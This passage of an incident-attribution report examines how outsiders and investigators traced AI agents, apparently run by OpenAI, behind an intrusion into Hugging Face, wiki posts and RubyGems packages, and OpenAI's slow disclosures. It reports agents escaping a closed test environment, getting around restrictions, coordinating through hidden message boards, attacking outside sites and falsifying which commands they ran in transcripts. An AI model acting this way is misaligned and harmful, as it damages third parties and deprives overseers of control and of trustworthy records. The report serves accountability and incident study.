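Only OpenAI could identify the models. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release model". A week later it said the second was an internal research prototype it had never planned to release. The technical report attributes most of the intrusion to this prototype. Stylistic fingerprints couldn't have identified it, because nobody outside OpenAI had writing samples known to be from it.

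### Mistakes that are possible with full access

OpenAI let two staff from the research organisation METR and one from Redwood Research spend six days on its premises examining the records. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had sent each other. They estimate that 1,200 agents took part in the exchange and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

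Even with these records, the investigators found it hard to tell individual agents apart. According to OpenAI's report, many agents shared one Artifactory credential, so the credential alone didn't identify which agent had left a given message. The agents also invented names for themselves. Wijk and colleagues at first took "PHASEONE" for a stage in a joint project and learned only on their third visit that it was part of an agent's name. Two agents with the same task had used it.

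In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, an agent had made it look as if it ran a different command from the one it really ran. All the cases they saw were small in scale. These falsifications hardly affect the conclusion that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because Hugging Face had its own log of the attack. They matter more for someone who wants to know which agent ran a particular command, since the transcript may be the only record.

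The investigation had other limits. The team had to rely on AI agents for much of the reading, and these were often unreliable. A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the final report, though the team states that OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report says so. OpenAI also chose the period covered, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all of the wiki activity fell outside that period, because it had stopped on 22 June apart from two days in July.

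OpenAI was also slow to respond, even though it had the records. In late May, an internal team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. On 27 June, staff traced another alert to the right evaluation but advised that there was no need to stop it. The leaders handling a related outage in early July didn't grasp the significance of the agents' activity.

UK AISI responded much more quickly to the incident in its own tests of OpenAI's models. Its monitoring detected unusual data transfers on 28 July, and it contained the activity within about an hour. UK AISI was running the evaluations itself, so it could stop them without first asking another organisation whose agents were responsible.

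### OpenAI's confirmations

The table gives the time from the first known activity to the first public attribution, along with what OpenAI accepted.

| Activity | First known activity | Public attribution | Days | OpenAI's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | 11 July | 21 July | 10 | Announced the attribution itself |
| DSE Wiki posts | 24 May | 4 September | 103 | Acknowledged on 5 September |
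| RubyGems packages | 5 May | 11 September | 129 | Called the tasks benign, but was still investigating on 15 September |
| Attempts on AIHW | 20 June | 23 September | 95 | Acknowledged involvement in intrusions into Australian government sites |
| Attempts on Data USA | 28 May | 23 September | 118 | Had confirmed the wiki agents, to which Transluce links the attempts |

Most of the delay in the wiki case came before anyone was looking. The researchers found the posts in late August and published their conclusion within about two weeks. The RubyGems maintainers, by contrast, noticed the packages almost immediately, but they lacked context for them until somebody found the wiki four months later.

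OpenAI's statements about the wiki became clearer over two days. Before the report appeared, a spokesperson told Reuters that the company couldn't respond meaningfully to findings it hadn't seen, but that the activity in Germany was unrelated to Hugging Face. Two people familiar with the matter said that OpenAI officials had known for weeks. On 5 September, the company acknowledged that its agents had written to outside websites and that it hadn't disclosed this, as SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports.

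This is credible evidence because OpenAI had no obvious reason to accept blame for somebody else's agents. It also removed the main uncertainty in the public evidence, which was whether OpenAI had run the agents or only supplied the model. But it didn't establish whether OpenAI's agents had used every site on the investigators' lists. When asked a few days later how many sites its agents had used, the company didn't answer directly.

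OpenAI's response on RubyGems is harder to interpret and falls short of the plain acknowledgement it gave for the wiki. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI agents attacked RubyGems before the Hugging Face hack*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI described the tasks as benign, which seems to imply that it accepted the agents as its own. Yet a day later, Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack*, still described the company as investigating the claim.

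On the day of Transluce's report, Australian Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI then released a statement acknowledging its involvement. Cable and colleagues consider it likely that these incidents overlap with the attempts they found, so the acknowledgement probably covers AIHW, but it doesn't cover the New Mexico library.

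A company's silence was poor evidence that its agents weren't involved. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published nine days before the wiki report, mentions agents that left messages in web addresses listed on a shared page. It presents this as a hypothetical example and names no outside site, so the owner of an affected wiki couldn't have recognised it. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* explains that OpenAI treated Hugging Face as a security incident and the wiki as a case of misalignment, meaning that its models had behaved in ways it didn't intend. The security classification led to disclosure within a day or so, but there were no published rules for disclosing misalignment.

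Meanwhile, the people who had to clean up knew very little. DSE Wiki's operator spent hours deleting pages. Helmut Leitner, who hosts that wiki and five others the agents used, told Reuters on 9 September that OpenAI hadn't contacted him. According to Willison, Kitts and colleagues report that OpenAI hadn't told RubyGems either. Willison thinks that either OpenAI couldn't find the attack in its old logs or it found the attack and decided not to tell the maintainers, and he considers both possibilities bad.

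### What outsiders could have concluded alone

If OpenAI had never confirmed anything, the evidence would have supported some of the five attribution claims much better than others.

| Claim | DSE Wiki | RubyGems | Hugging Face before 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine origin | Established | Established | Established |
| Model origin | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Deployment origin | Very likely one group of agents with related tasks | June packages likely from the wiki group, May packages less certain | Very likely one coordinated group |
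| Operator responsibility | Probably OpenAI | OpenAI if the link to the wiki is right | Unknown |
| Autonomy | Likely | Likely | Likely for individual steps, unknown for the goal |

The agents likely acted autonomously, but outsiders could not confirm this because they could read only what the agents had published. The agents' instructions and reasoning remained inside OpenAI. Von Arx told Reuters it seemed extremely unlikely that OpenAI wanted its agents to coordinate in this way, and the agents' efforts to get around restrictions support her view. Shambaugh lacked the same kind of evidence, so he could not determine whether MJ Rathbun's operator had ordered the attack on him.

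The outsiders also couldn't tell from OpenAI's name how many groups of agents it was running. The wiki agents and the Hugging Face attackers both belonged to OpenAI and used improvised message boards. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers thought they were separate groups, because OpenAI had authorised the wiki agents to access the web, while the Hugging Face attackers had to escape from a closed environment. OpenAI's spokesperson also said the two episodes were unrelated. An investigator who treated "OpenAI's agents" as one deployment would have combined evidence about different tasks, permissions and possibly models.

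In two of the cases, experts' initial lists of possible explanations left out the correct one. Socket's suggestions in May didn't include agents trying to answer research questions. Hugging Face considered a hosted model whose safeguards an attacker had bypassed and an open-weight model without restrictions, but not an AI company testing its own models with reduced safeguards. More log entries of the same kind might not have helped either company, because Socket didn't have the wiki to compare against and Hugging Face needed a reply from the company whose test had gone wrong.
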